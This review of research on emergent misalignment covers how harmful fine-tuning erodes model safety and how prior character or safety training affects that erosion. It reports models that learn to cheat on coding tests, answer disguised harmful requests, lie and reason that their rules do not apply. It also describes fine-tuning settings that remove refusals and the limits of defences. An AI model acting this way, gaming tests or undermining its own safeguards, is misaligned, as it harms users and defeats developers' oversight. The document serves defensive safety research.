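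Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the trait training. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. The trait-trained model therefore learned much of the narrow lesson but generalised less from it, as the character view predicts.

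But this second experiment used a different comparison model that had not yet been through that stage of reinforcement learning. The trait-trained model therefore differed from it in the amount of training as well as the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the model's behaviour harder to change. Fine-tuning the first experiment's comparison model on the same medical data would have separated the effect of the traits from the effect of the additional training.

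### When reinforcement learning rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a trained character survives reinforcement learning that directly rewards misbehaviour. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on one of three constitutions. Each contained five rules, which told the model to favour America, prefer certain cheeses, tell the truth, refuse to cause harm and not cheat on tests. The first constitution gave no reasons for the rules, the second gave as the reason that the model's constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from American interests. The character training combined 25 million tokens of synthetic documents, 5,104 example answers, and 60 steps of reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the constitution.

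They then rewarded each model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. Before this stage, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to about 8% of new requests in the mathematical form, and the character-trained models did so for at most 1.4%. After 60 steps, the rates were 82% for the original and 60% for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

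Continuing to reward the constitution on the other prompts slowed the change, but the character-trained models still reached 65% by step 120. The odds calculation predicts this kind of delay for a stronger default character.

The delay doesn't seem to come from the rule against harm, because when Khursheed and colleagues left that rule out of the character training, the model learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as it did with the rule included. This suggests that the delay comes from the extra training, or from having a constitution at all, rather than from the constitution's specific values. The test isn't a complete control, because the model still learned the other rules.

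The type of constitution made little difference, as models trained on the three versions gave harmful answers at overlapping rates. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating on tests, and results differed no more between the two constitutions they compared than between repeat runs. Explanations had seemed more useful in *Model Spec Midtraining*, but those concerned ethics, whereas here the rule against harm rested on the claim that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Later reinforcement learning often weakened the preference for America, so the experiment doesn't show that a better reason would fail.

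The character training still had some effect after the later fine-tuning. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. After the coding experiment, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original on a set of text-based tasks unlike the coding environments. After training on the disguised harmful requests, lying rose in the original model but barely rose in the character-trained ones.

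These results suggest that a character can limit how far misbehaviour spreads even when it can't prevent the rewarded behaviour. The study didn't test this for emergent misalignment, because blatant misalignment on the standard questions stayed near zero in every model, including the original. It also used a single base model and one character-training run per constitution.

### Changing pretraining in a synthetic world

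None of these experiments varied pretraining, which supplies the characters. Askin and colleagues varied it in a small model that they trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt represents a walk through a network of abstract steps. A domain determines which steps can appear and how they connect, and a task determines which steps the model should output. Every task has two acceptable answers, such as the last step of the walk or the first. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful.

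They pretrained models on different proportions of the two answers, then trained every model to give the aligned answer in all domains and tasks. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers for one task in one domain and measured how much more likely the misaligned answer became in other domains.

For the easiest task, the increase in misalignment in other domains stayed between 15% and 18%, whether misaligned answers made up 32.5% or 100% of the pretraining data. For the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15%. The fine-tuned domain also changed more, so the researchers calculated relative spread by dividing the increase in other domains by the increase in the fine-tuned one. This ratio rose from 20% to 37%. These figures imply that the increase in the fine-tuned domain grew only from about 35% to 41%, so most of the extra misalignment came from wider generalisation.

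This is controlled evidence that pretraining data can change how broadly a model generalises from identical narrow data. It supports the character view only indirectly, because the artificial language has no speakers and the misaligned answer doesn't suggest malice. Generalisation from one domain to another evidently doesn't require a character.

The experiment also leaves the cause uncertain, because raising the share of misaligned answers lowers the share of aligned ones. At 100% misaligned, the model was not trained on the aligned answers until after pretraining. The wider spread on the hard task might therefore come from familiarity with the misaligned answer, or from having learned the aligned one late and poorly. Adding misaligned examples while keeping the number of aligned ones fixed would help separate these explanations.

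## The view that the later fine-tuning run matters more than the history

The explanations so far attribute the damage to a model's earlier training. A sceptic can reply that changing the harmful run's own settings, such as its length and learning rate, can make the same model look robust or fragile. If these settings account for most of the variation, training history is a minor factor, and some of its apparent effects may only reflect settings that suited one model better than another.

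Run settings can have large effects. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports results from training a Llama 2 chat model for one pass through the harmless Alpaca instructions. The model's rate of highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 15.8% with a low learning rate and batches of 64 examples, but to 46.4% with a higher learning rate and batches of 16. The model and data were the same, so the change in settings alone nearly tripled the rate of highly harmful answers after fine-tuning.

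*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that most safety experiments use one run with fixed settings, and that the effects of learning rate and optimiser remain largely unexplored. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used low learning rates on models that were already unusually safe.

### Emergent misalignment as overtraining

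Schreiber and Goldstein make the most detailed case for the sceptical view. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code, and trained a matching copy of each on secure code. They used two random seeds for all but one of the open models.

Their test uses 240 unfinished sentences, which base models can complete as easily as instruct models. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun". A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the researchers measured the gap between the two copies' average scores.

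The original result was replicated in GPT-4o, though at a lower rate. On the eight questions from the first experiment, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code model. Only two of the 12 open models had a significant gap with both seeds, and three more had one with a single seed. The table shows these five models. Training ran for 40 steps, and the "last safe step" is the latest saved checkpoint at which the gap was not significant.

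| Model | Gap, seed 1 | Gap, seed 2 | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8; 8 | 93.3%; 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24; 12 | 96.6%; 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

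Across the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has nearly mastered the task. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks from the percentages, because a real gap in misalignment can fail to reach statistical significance. They also searched backwards from the end of each run, so a chance dip in misalignment late in training could make a step count as safe.

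OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't release intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. This was a single run, and the size of the original gap is unclear because the paper elsewhere reports it as 13.4 percentage points on the same test, which would be 1.34 points out of 10.

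Longer fine-tuning can also overcome a defence. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

However, more training doesn't always do more harm. In the 2023 Alpaca experiments, Llama 2's rate of highly harmful answers was 16.1% after one pass through the data and 13.0% after five, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 31.8% to 23.0%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* contrasts this with work by Lyu and colleagues, in which harm generally rose with more passes. The Alpaca data were harmless, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on insecure code, but the number of passes is evidently a poor guide to damage in general.

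### Whether equal learning brings equal misalignment

If misalignment depends on how much a model learns from the harmful data, two runs that reach the same training loss should be about equally misaligned, however they got there. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

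They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Such a pair might mean that one schedule let the model learn the financial lesson without the broader harm. They recorded the largest difference in alignment score among these pairs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

With the 24 questions from the original misalignment experiment, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 ordinary user questions, and to about 2 with 320 questions on harmful subjects. The 16 to 17 point difference was probably noise, since picking the largest difference among many pairs favors scores that are extreme by chance. No schedule produced a clearly better model at equal or lower loss.

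Training loss predicted alignment scores well on the harmful subjects, with a correlation of 0.84. On the ordinary questions the correlation was 0.51, so loss accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as loss fell in other combinations of model and dataset, though with some fluctuation.

These results support the sceptic's view of what happens within one model. A less harmful solution does exist, though, since Soligo and colleagues found one by adding a KL divergence penalty. The schedule experiments also don't test the effect of history, because every run began from the same weights. A model with a different training history might reach the same training loss and end up much less misaligned.

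### Where early stopping fails

Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments with bad medical advice are the main evidence against treating emergent misalignment as simple overtraining. All 12 open models, including the smallest, became misaligned early in training. In 11 of them, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. By then, the training loss had completed an average of only 38.6% of its eventual decrease, and no model reached 90% before becoming misaligned.

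Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the medical data and their test, which includes questions about harm and human safety. A model that learns to give reckless health advice will do badly on such questions. They therefore also used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that seven of the 12 models became less truthful. Stopping early prevented this in four of the seven while keeping 90% of the progress. They report four out of six because they leave out the model that had no safe checkpoint.

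The overlap is a reasonable explanation, but it limits their conclusion. Early stopping works best when the harmful data have little to do with the behaviour a developer is worried about. Many of the experiments on training history use bad medical or financial advice, so a developer can't assume that a shorter run would have removed the effect.

Early stopping can also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the two consistently affected models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. Early stopping helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more. Under the "evil" prompt, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned completions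 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained copy and 36% for the copy trained on secure code.

### One recipe and eight models

Domingues and colleagues instead kept the fine-tuning run fixed and compared eight released models. They trained each model only once on each of the 13 datasets, using LoRA at rank 32. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They removed items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data so that a model couldn't score as broadly misaligned just by repeating what it learned from that data.

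The shift score is a share of the largest possible rise, so it can differ greatly from the raw change, especially for deception, which was already common before fine-tuning. Ministral-3-14B gave deceptive answers 57.8% of the time before harmful fine-tuning, which raised the rate by an average of 27.3 percentage points. The rate could have risen by at most 42.2 points, so the shift is about 0.65. Abusive answers rose more than twice as much, by 63.3 points from a starting rate of 1.8%, but their shift is almost the same, at about 0.64.

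The table shows each model's average shift and a check on whether it learned the behaviour in its training data. Two of the datasets directly train hallucination and sycophancy, and the last two columns give the shift in those behaviours.

| Model | Average shift | Hallucination, after training on it | Sycophancy, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
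| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The two models that seem most robust barely learned the behaviours they were trained on. The check for this is rough, because it uses only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions, all on subjects missing from the training data. But a model that hasn't learned the narrow behaviour has nothing to generalise, so its low score is poor evidence of resistance.

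Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture may explain its result. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the mechanism by which most language models combine information from different tokens. The other 48 use a state-space mechanism. Domingues and colleagues' LoRA adapter changed the attention weights in the 16 full-attention layers and another component (the MLP) in all 64, but did not change the state-space weights. The adapter may therefore have influenced this model less than the others. They offer this only as a possibility, and it remains untested. Full fine-tuning, or an adapter that also changed the state-space weights, would test it. They give no similar explanation for Gemma-4-31B.

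Even without these two models, the average shifts range from 0.197 to 0.565, and how much each model learned doesn't explain their order. Qwen3-32B learned hallucination almost as thoroughly as Llama-3.3-70B and sycophancy more thoroughly, yet its average shift was about a third smaller. The harmful content clearly caused the shifts, since copies trained on harmful answers shifted by an average of 0.233, compared with −0.023 for copies trained on harmless answers.

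The models also ranked in a fairly similar order from one dataset to another. The rank correlation between pairs of datasets averaged 0.80, though the two models that barely learned probably raise that figure because they came last so often. This consistency would be hard to explain if the starting model made no difference.

### The dispute over model size

Size is one way in which starting models differ, and here the two large comparisons disagree.

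| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Domingues and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, from 4 to 671 billion parameters | 8, from 4 to 70 billion parameters |
| Harmful data | Insecure code; bad medical advice (open models only) | 13 datasets |
| Learning rate | Set separately for each model | The same for all |
| Seeds | 2 for nearly all open models on code | 1 |
| Damage measured against | A copy trained on secure code | The model before fine-tuning |
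| Relation to size | *r* = 0.67 for code, 0.90 for medical advice | No clear relation |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different ranges of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested nothing that large. Among the nine open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation between size and the published gaps is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the correlation between size and the published averages is about −0.06. The two studies may therefore be compatible on insecure code, with size making little difference until a model is very large.

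The medical result is harder to reconcile. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B was misaligned about 42% of the time after training on bad medical data, and Qwen3-8B at most 9%. In Domingues and colleagues' results, averaged over all 13 datasets, Qwen3-8B shifted more than Qwen3-32B. The studies use different data, questions and training settings, any of which could reverse the order.

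Neither study isolates the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation that depends heavily on a few very large models from different families, and they acknowledge that family could be the real cause. They also set the learning rate separately for each model, using rules of thumb about scale. Their GPT-4o experiment shows how much the learning rate can matter, so this choice might explain some of the apparent effect of size.

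Whether a model appears vulnerable can depend on the fine-tuning data. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed no increase in misalignment from insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, but it was the second most affected model in the study by Domingues and colleagues, which used insecure code as only one of 13 datasets. In the latter study, the insecure-code models' share of misaligned answers on the eight original questions was zero to two decimal places, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Someone who tested only insecure code with those questions would have concluded that models of this size were safe.

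### What a test of history would need

Fine-tuning settings and data can make a large difference to a single model, but the evidence doesn't show that they matter more than history, because neither large study varied both under controlled conditions. Results also varied widely between models fine-tuned with the same recipe, which is good evidence that the starting model matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves report that models that started out better aligned had larger drops in alignment, which would be another effect of the starting model.

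Starting models differ in more than their training history, and Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control training from pretraining onwards. Base and instruct versions of the same model are closer to a controlled comparison, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results include two such pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74 points, about twice its base model's 1.82, and became misaligned much earlier in the run. For Qwen3-30B, the base model had the larger gap, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.27 for the instruct version. Post-training may therefore increase vulnerability in one family and reduce it in another. These comparisons are inconclusive because the learning rates may have differed and the gaps varied considerably between seeds.

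That variation is also a problem for research on training history. The gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 1.36 points larger with one seed than with the other, and three models counted as affected with only one of their two seeds. Many of the experiments on midtraining and character training used one run per condition, so small differences between histories could be due to chance.

A better experiment would start from one base model and make two versions that differ in a single training stage, for example in the kind of safety examples used in post-training, using the same number of tokens. It would then fine-tune both versions on matched harmful and harmless answers. Testing each combination with three learning rates and three seeds would take 36 runs. Making each version more than once would also show how much the results of the earlier stage vary by chance.

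Several learning rates are necessary because a single rate can favour one history over another. For example, a sharper version may look fragile only because the rate was too high for it. Saved checkpoints are just as important because one version may learn the harmful task faster and so appear more vulnerable at step 40. Comparing the versions at equal loss on the new task, as Watts and colleagues did for forgetting, would avoid this problem.

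The researchers could then plot misalignment against how much of the harmful task each version had learned. If the two curves match at every learning rate, the earlier stage changed at most how fast the model learned, and the sceptic would be right about that stage. If one version is consistently more misaligned after learning the same amount, its history has changed how it generalises from the harmful task, and the researchers can compare the gap between the curves directly with the effect of changing the learning rate.

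## Does more safety training beforehand protect a model or expose it?

In one experiment, a model with safety training gave fewer harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning than the same model without it. In another, the best-aligned models lost the most alignment, much as the rebound theory would suggest. Both results can be true, because a model that starts out better aligned can lose more alignment than other models and still end up ahead of them.

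### Safety-trained models finish safer

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) made an early comparison in *Vaccine* using two copies of the base version of Llama-2-7B. They gave only one copy safety training, on 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned both copies to label 1,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative, after replacing some of the sentences with harmful requests and compliant answers. The table shows how often each copy gave a harmful answer to 500 new harmful requests, according to a moderation model.

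| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | No safety training | Safety training first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2% | 48.6% |
| 1% | 65.6% | 49.8% |
| 5% | 81.0% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 55.2% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 60.0% |

The safety-trained copy did better by 16 to 28 percentage points whenever the data contained anything harmful. The paper's text reports a reduction of more than 30%, which matches only the 5% row, and only if it means a relative reduction rather than percentage points.

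The top row reverses the order because the copy without safety training could not answer questions properly. The base model had never learned to, and the copy had learned from the film-review data to reply in one word. When asked how to blind someone temporarily, it answered "blind", which the moderation model marked as harmless. A few harmful examples were enough to teach it to write full answers. Its score of 34.2% is therefore not evidence that safety training exposes a model.

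In the other rows, the safety-trained copy finished safer, but that doesn't show it was harder to change. The base model already gave harmful answers 72.6% of the time before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on data that was 20% harmful raised that rate by only 6.6 points. The safety-trained copy's rate was 11.4 points higher after fine-tuning with 20% harmful data than with none. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't give that copy's rate before fine-tuning, but it suggests that the copy may have lost more safety than the base model and still finished safer because it started much safer.

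That lead shrank with more fine-tuning. With 5% harmful data, the safety-trained copy was 30.0 points better after fine-tuning on 500 examples but only 13.6 points better after 2,500. The lead was also smaller on school mathematics, at about 10 points, where fine-tuning used more examples and 50 passes through them instead of 20. It was about 5 points on general instructions.

### Better-aligned models fall further

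The main evidence for exposure comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who measured their models' alignment before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Models with higher starting scores tended to fall further. The correlation between starting score and change in score was −0.60, both before and after controlling for model size.

A model can lose more safety than another and still end up safer. Suppose model A's safety score falls from 95 to 70 and model B's falls from 75 to 60. A has lost 25 points and B only 15, but A is still 10 points safer. A developer choosing which model to release would pick A, while a researcher studying how easily training changes a model might call A more fragile.

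The correlation is also weaker evidence of fragility than it looks, because the change is calculated by subtracting the starting score. If harmful fine-tuning took every model to 50, a model that started at 90 would fall by 40 points and one that started at 60 would fall by 10. The correlation between starting score and change would be −1, even though every model ended with the same score.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. If the starting and final scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the correlation between the starting score and the change is

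−√((1 − *ρ*)/2)

When the two scores are unrelated, this gives −0.71. To get −0.60, *ρ* has to be 0.28, in which case models that started better aligned would also tend to finish better aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein don't report how spread out the scores were, so we can't tell how much of their correlation comes from the arithmetic alone. Controlling for size doesn't help, because the starting score is still part of both quantities being compared.

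Their *p*-value of 0.002 also makes the result look more certain than it is. A correlation of −0.60 across 12 or 13 models would give a *p*-value of 0.03 to 0.04. The lower value would fit if they counted each model's two fine-tuning runs as separate data points, although both runs share a starting score.

The comparison with secure code avoids the arithmetic problem, because the gap between the final scores of the insecure-code and secure-code copies doesn't include the starting score. Schreiber and Goldstein report in their appendix that starting alignment did not predict this gap (*r* = −0.15, *p* = 0.50). They concede that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm. In the example, this would be true if harmless training left A at 82 and B at 72, because the harmful content would then have lowered each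 model's score by 12 points.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's loss of alignment came from the harmful content rather than from general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Its alignment score fell from 91.8% to 90.4% after fine-tuning on secure code, compared with 77.0% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Base and instruct versions of the same model

The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies was larger in the instruct version than in the base model for DeepSeek-V3.1, but smaller for Qwen3-30B. The table adds two Llama pairs from the same study and gives the gap for each seed.

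| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.34; 2.29 | 3.06; 4.42 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 instruct) | 0.99; 2.06 | 0.33; −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.34; 1.00 | 0.29; 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 (one seed) | 0.22; 0.18 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the strongest evidence that more safety training beforehand exposes a model. Both of its two gaps were larger than either of its base model's. But the gaps varied so much between seeds that a *t*-test on these four numbers gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, so the difference could be due to chance.

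The larger Llama pair follows the Qwen pattern, and neither version of the smallest model had a significant gap. If post-training generally exposed models to emergent misalignment, the DeepSeek pattern should appear more often. The comparison can't isolate safety training, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. In the larger Llama pair, the instruct version also comes from a later release than the base.

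### The amount of safety training

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more safety training helps by varying the amount for each of two methods designed to make safety last. One was the paper's own method. The other was Booster, an earlier method that trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful training lowers its loss on harmful answers as little as possible. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000, 2,500 or 4,972 harmful requests paired with safe answers, then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across three tasks.

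| Safety examples | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.3% | 6.4% |
| 2,500 | 25.0% | 3.5% |
| 4,972 | 13.1% | 1.3% |

With both methods, models given more safety training ended up safer. *Language Models Resist Alignment* found the opposite, with more positive training leading to worse models, but it used ordinary fine-tuning followed by training on only negative examples. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters.

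The choice of method mattered even more. Antibody with 1,000 examples did better than Booster with nearly five times as many. However, Antibody also changes how the later fine-tuning works, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training.

### Keeping the reward high for nearby models

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) changes the reinforcement learning used for safety training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward of the model's answers. The paper's method, FRPO, instead tries to raise the reward of the worst model that later fine-tuning could produce within a set limit on KL divergence from the current model.

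Nobody can train and test all those models, but the researchers derived an equivalent objective that needs only the current model's answers. Apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model, it is

−*λ* log(average of e^(−*r*/*λ*))

where *r* is the reward for an answer and *λ* controls how heavily bad answers count. The reasoning is that later training does the most damage for a given KL divergence by shifting probability towards bad answers that the model already sometimes gives. A model that rarely gives bad answers leaves less room for this.

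For example, suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favor the second because its average is higher, 0.9 against 0.8. With *λ* = 0.2, the formula gives the first model 0.8 and the second only 0.45. With *λ* = 2, the second scores 0.87, again higher than the first. As *λ* grows, the method approaches GRPO, the ordinary form of reinforcement learning it modifies.

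Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using GRPO for some copies and FRPO for others. They kept all the copies at about the same KL divergence from the original model, so the comparison is between kinds of safety training, not amounts. After later fine-tuning on Alpaca or school mathematics, the FRPO copies refused more harmful requests than the GRPO copies and learned the new task about as well. On the mathematics test, the Mistral copies scored 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO.

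The clearest numbers come from a test of capability. The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and another with FRPO, and both then solved 73.0% of the test problems. After fine-tuning on 25,000 programming examples, the GRPO version solved 42.3% and the best FRPO version 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost identical. The FRPO figure is the best result from seven values of *λ*, but all seven beat GRPO.

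Adding sharpness-aware minimisation, the method that reduced forgetting in pretraining, to GRPO also helped preserve safety, though less than FRPO did. Sharpness-aware minimisation protects against small changes in the weights, many of which hardly affect the model's answers, whereas FRPO protects against changes in the answers themselves.

FRPO's protection depends on the later run staying within the KL limit. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, duration and fine-tuning method, most runs stayed below a divergence of about 0.3 per token. Above that level, the models' helpfulness collapsed. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the usual setting, reduced safety slightly more and helpfulness much more than the usual rate did. The programming experiment had to use LoRA because full fine-tuning caused a large loss of mathematical ability.

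Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that the limit is reasonable because runs that exceed it ruin the model anyway. That makes sense for a developer who wants a useful model, but someone trying to remove a model's refusals might accept the damage. They also used only ordinary data in the later runs, so they haven't shown that FRPO protects a model against harmful fine-tuning.

One of their side experiments also bears on the amount of safety training. When they let safety training move the model further from its original behaviour, without reducing its helpfulness, more of its safety survived later fine-tuning. A tight limit on that movement had left the method too little room to find a stable solution.

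### Practising what the model forgets first

Fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its safety training more easily than the rest. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, repeatedly tested a model on its own safety examples during later fine-tuning and counted how often it forgot each one, meaning that its answer changed from safe to harmful. Adding 10% or 20% harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples. The model forgot many of the same examples whatever the fine-tuning task or the share of harmful data. The loss on these examples also rose more than on others when the researchers disturbed the weights, which suggests the model had learned them less securely.

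Their method begins with a rehearsal. They fine-tune a safety-trained model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data and divide its safety examples into those it forgets at least once and those it never forgets. They then repeat the safety training with two changes:

1. The training program draws more often from whichever group currently has the higher loss. In the simplest version of the rule, two groups that start at 50% each and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 would move to about 35% and 65% after one update with a step size of 1.
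2. It applies the uphill step from sharpness-aware minimisation to that group's loss. This disturbance counts for more as training proceeds.

The objective is therefore to make the worse-performing group as safe as possible, both at the current weights and after a small harmful change to them. Ordinary safety training minimises the average loss, which depends mostly on the larger, more secure group.

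In the main test, the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama model 2,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on four tasks with 10% harmful data. The model gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time on average, compared with 34.5% after ordinary safety training on the same examples. The improvement ranged from 3.4 points on general instructions to 12.9 on film reviews. Dividing the examples into two groups lowered the rate on film reviews from 26.4% to 20.0%.

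Most of the new method's benefit in fine-tuning on film reviews was there even without harmful data. The rates were 12.4% with the new method and 23.1% with ordinary safety training when none of the data was harmful, and 25.3% and 38.8% when 20% was. Going from one to five passes through the data raised the rate by similar amounts, 5.4 points with the new method and 5.2 with ordinary training. The method seems either to make a model safer before fine-tuning starts or to protect it early in the run, without slowing the later decline.

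The researchers say the method doesn't entirely prevent the loss of alignment. Its protection was partial throughout, so there is no clear point at which it fails. The later runs used a single learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the method's limits at higher rates are unknown.

### Weakening the harmful gradients

Antibody tries to leave harmful examples with little influence on the weights. Its safety training combines the usual loss on safe answers with a penalty on

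*L*harm(*θ*) − min *L*harm(*φ*), for *φ* within a distance *ρ* of *θ*

where *L*harm is the loss on harmful answers, *θ* is the current weights and *φ* is any nearby set of weights. The penalty measures how much a short harmful run could lower that loss. If the gradient on harmful examples has a length of 4, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.4. With a gradient of length 0.5, the same move lowers it by only 0.05. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for places where a loss can't easily rise, but Antibody looks for places where the loss on harmful answers can't easily fall.

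During safety training, the model also learns to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. During later fine-tuning, the training program compares the probability the model gives to each example's answer with the probability it gives to a stock refusal. It reduces the weight of examples where the refusal is relatively likely, since those are probably harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time in Llama-2-7B, which they fine-tuned on school mathematics with 20% harmful data.

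| Method | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the penalty on harmful gradients | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With weighting during fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With refusal after a simulated harmful step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Only the second row shows the effect of changing earlier training alone. That change accounts for a little under half of the total reduction. The weighting works only if a company controls the fine-tuning, so it would not protect a model whose weights anyone can download and train.

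The complete method kept harmful answers below 10% after 100 passes through the mathematics data. It began to fail at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the standard setting. It was also much weaker on general instructions than on mathematics, with 24.2% of answers harmful after 100 passes, compared with 39.5% for ordinary safety training. Duration alone can't explain the weaker result, because both runs had the same number of passes.

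Safety training and the later attack used different harmful examples, but both sets came from collections based on BeaverTails, so a model might be less well prepared for another kind of harmful data. Both these tests and those of vulnerability-aware alignment counted harmful answers to harmful requests, so they don't show whether either method prevents emergent misalignment.

### The same methods in different tests

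Chen and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both compared their methods with Booster and with Vaccine, the method the 2024 paper is named after. Vaccine disturbs a model's internal activity during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe despite the disturbance. Both groups used the same four fine-tuning tasks, and the table gives the average rate of harmful answers.

| Safety training | Chen and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
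|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.5% | 33.6% |
| Vaccine | 31.3% | 40.9% |
| Booster | 34.8% | 19.0% |
| The group's own method | 24.8% | 7.0% |

Ordinary safety training worked about equally well in both papers, but Vaccine and Booster did not. Vaccine helped slightly in one paper and did harm in the other, while Booster had no benefit in one and cut harmful answers by more than two-fifths in the other. Chen and colleagues gave their models 2,000 examples of safety training, then used full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 10% harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues gave theirs 4,972 examples, then used LoRA at 10⁻⁵ with 20% harmful data. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of safety training examples to 2,500, Booster did much worse, so the benefit of a particular kind of safety training can depend on how much of it the model receives.

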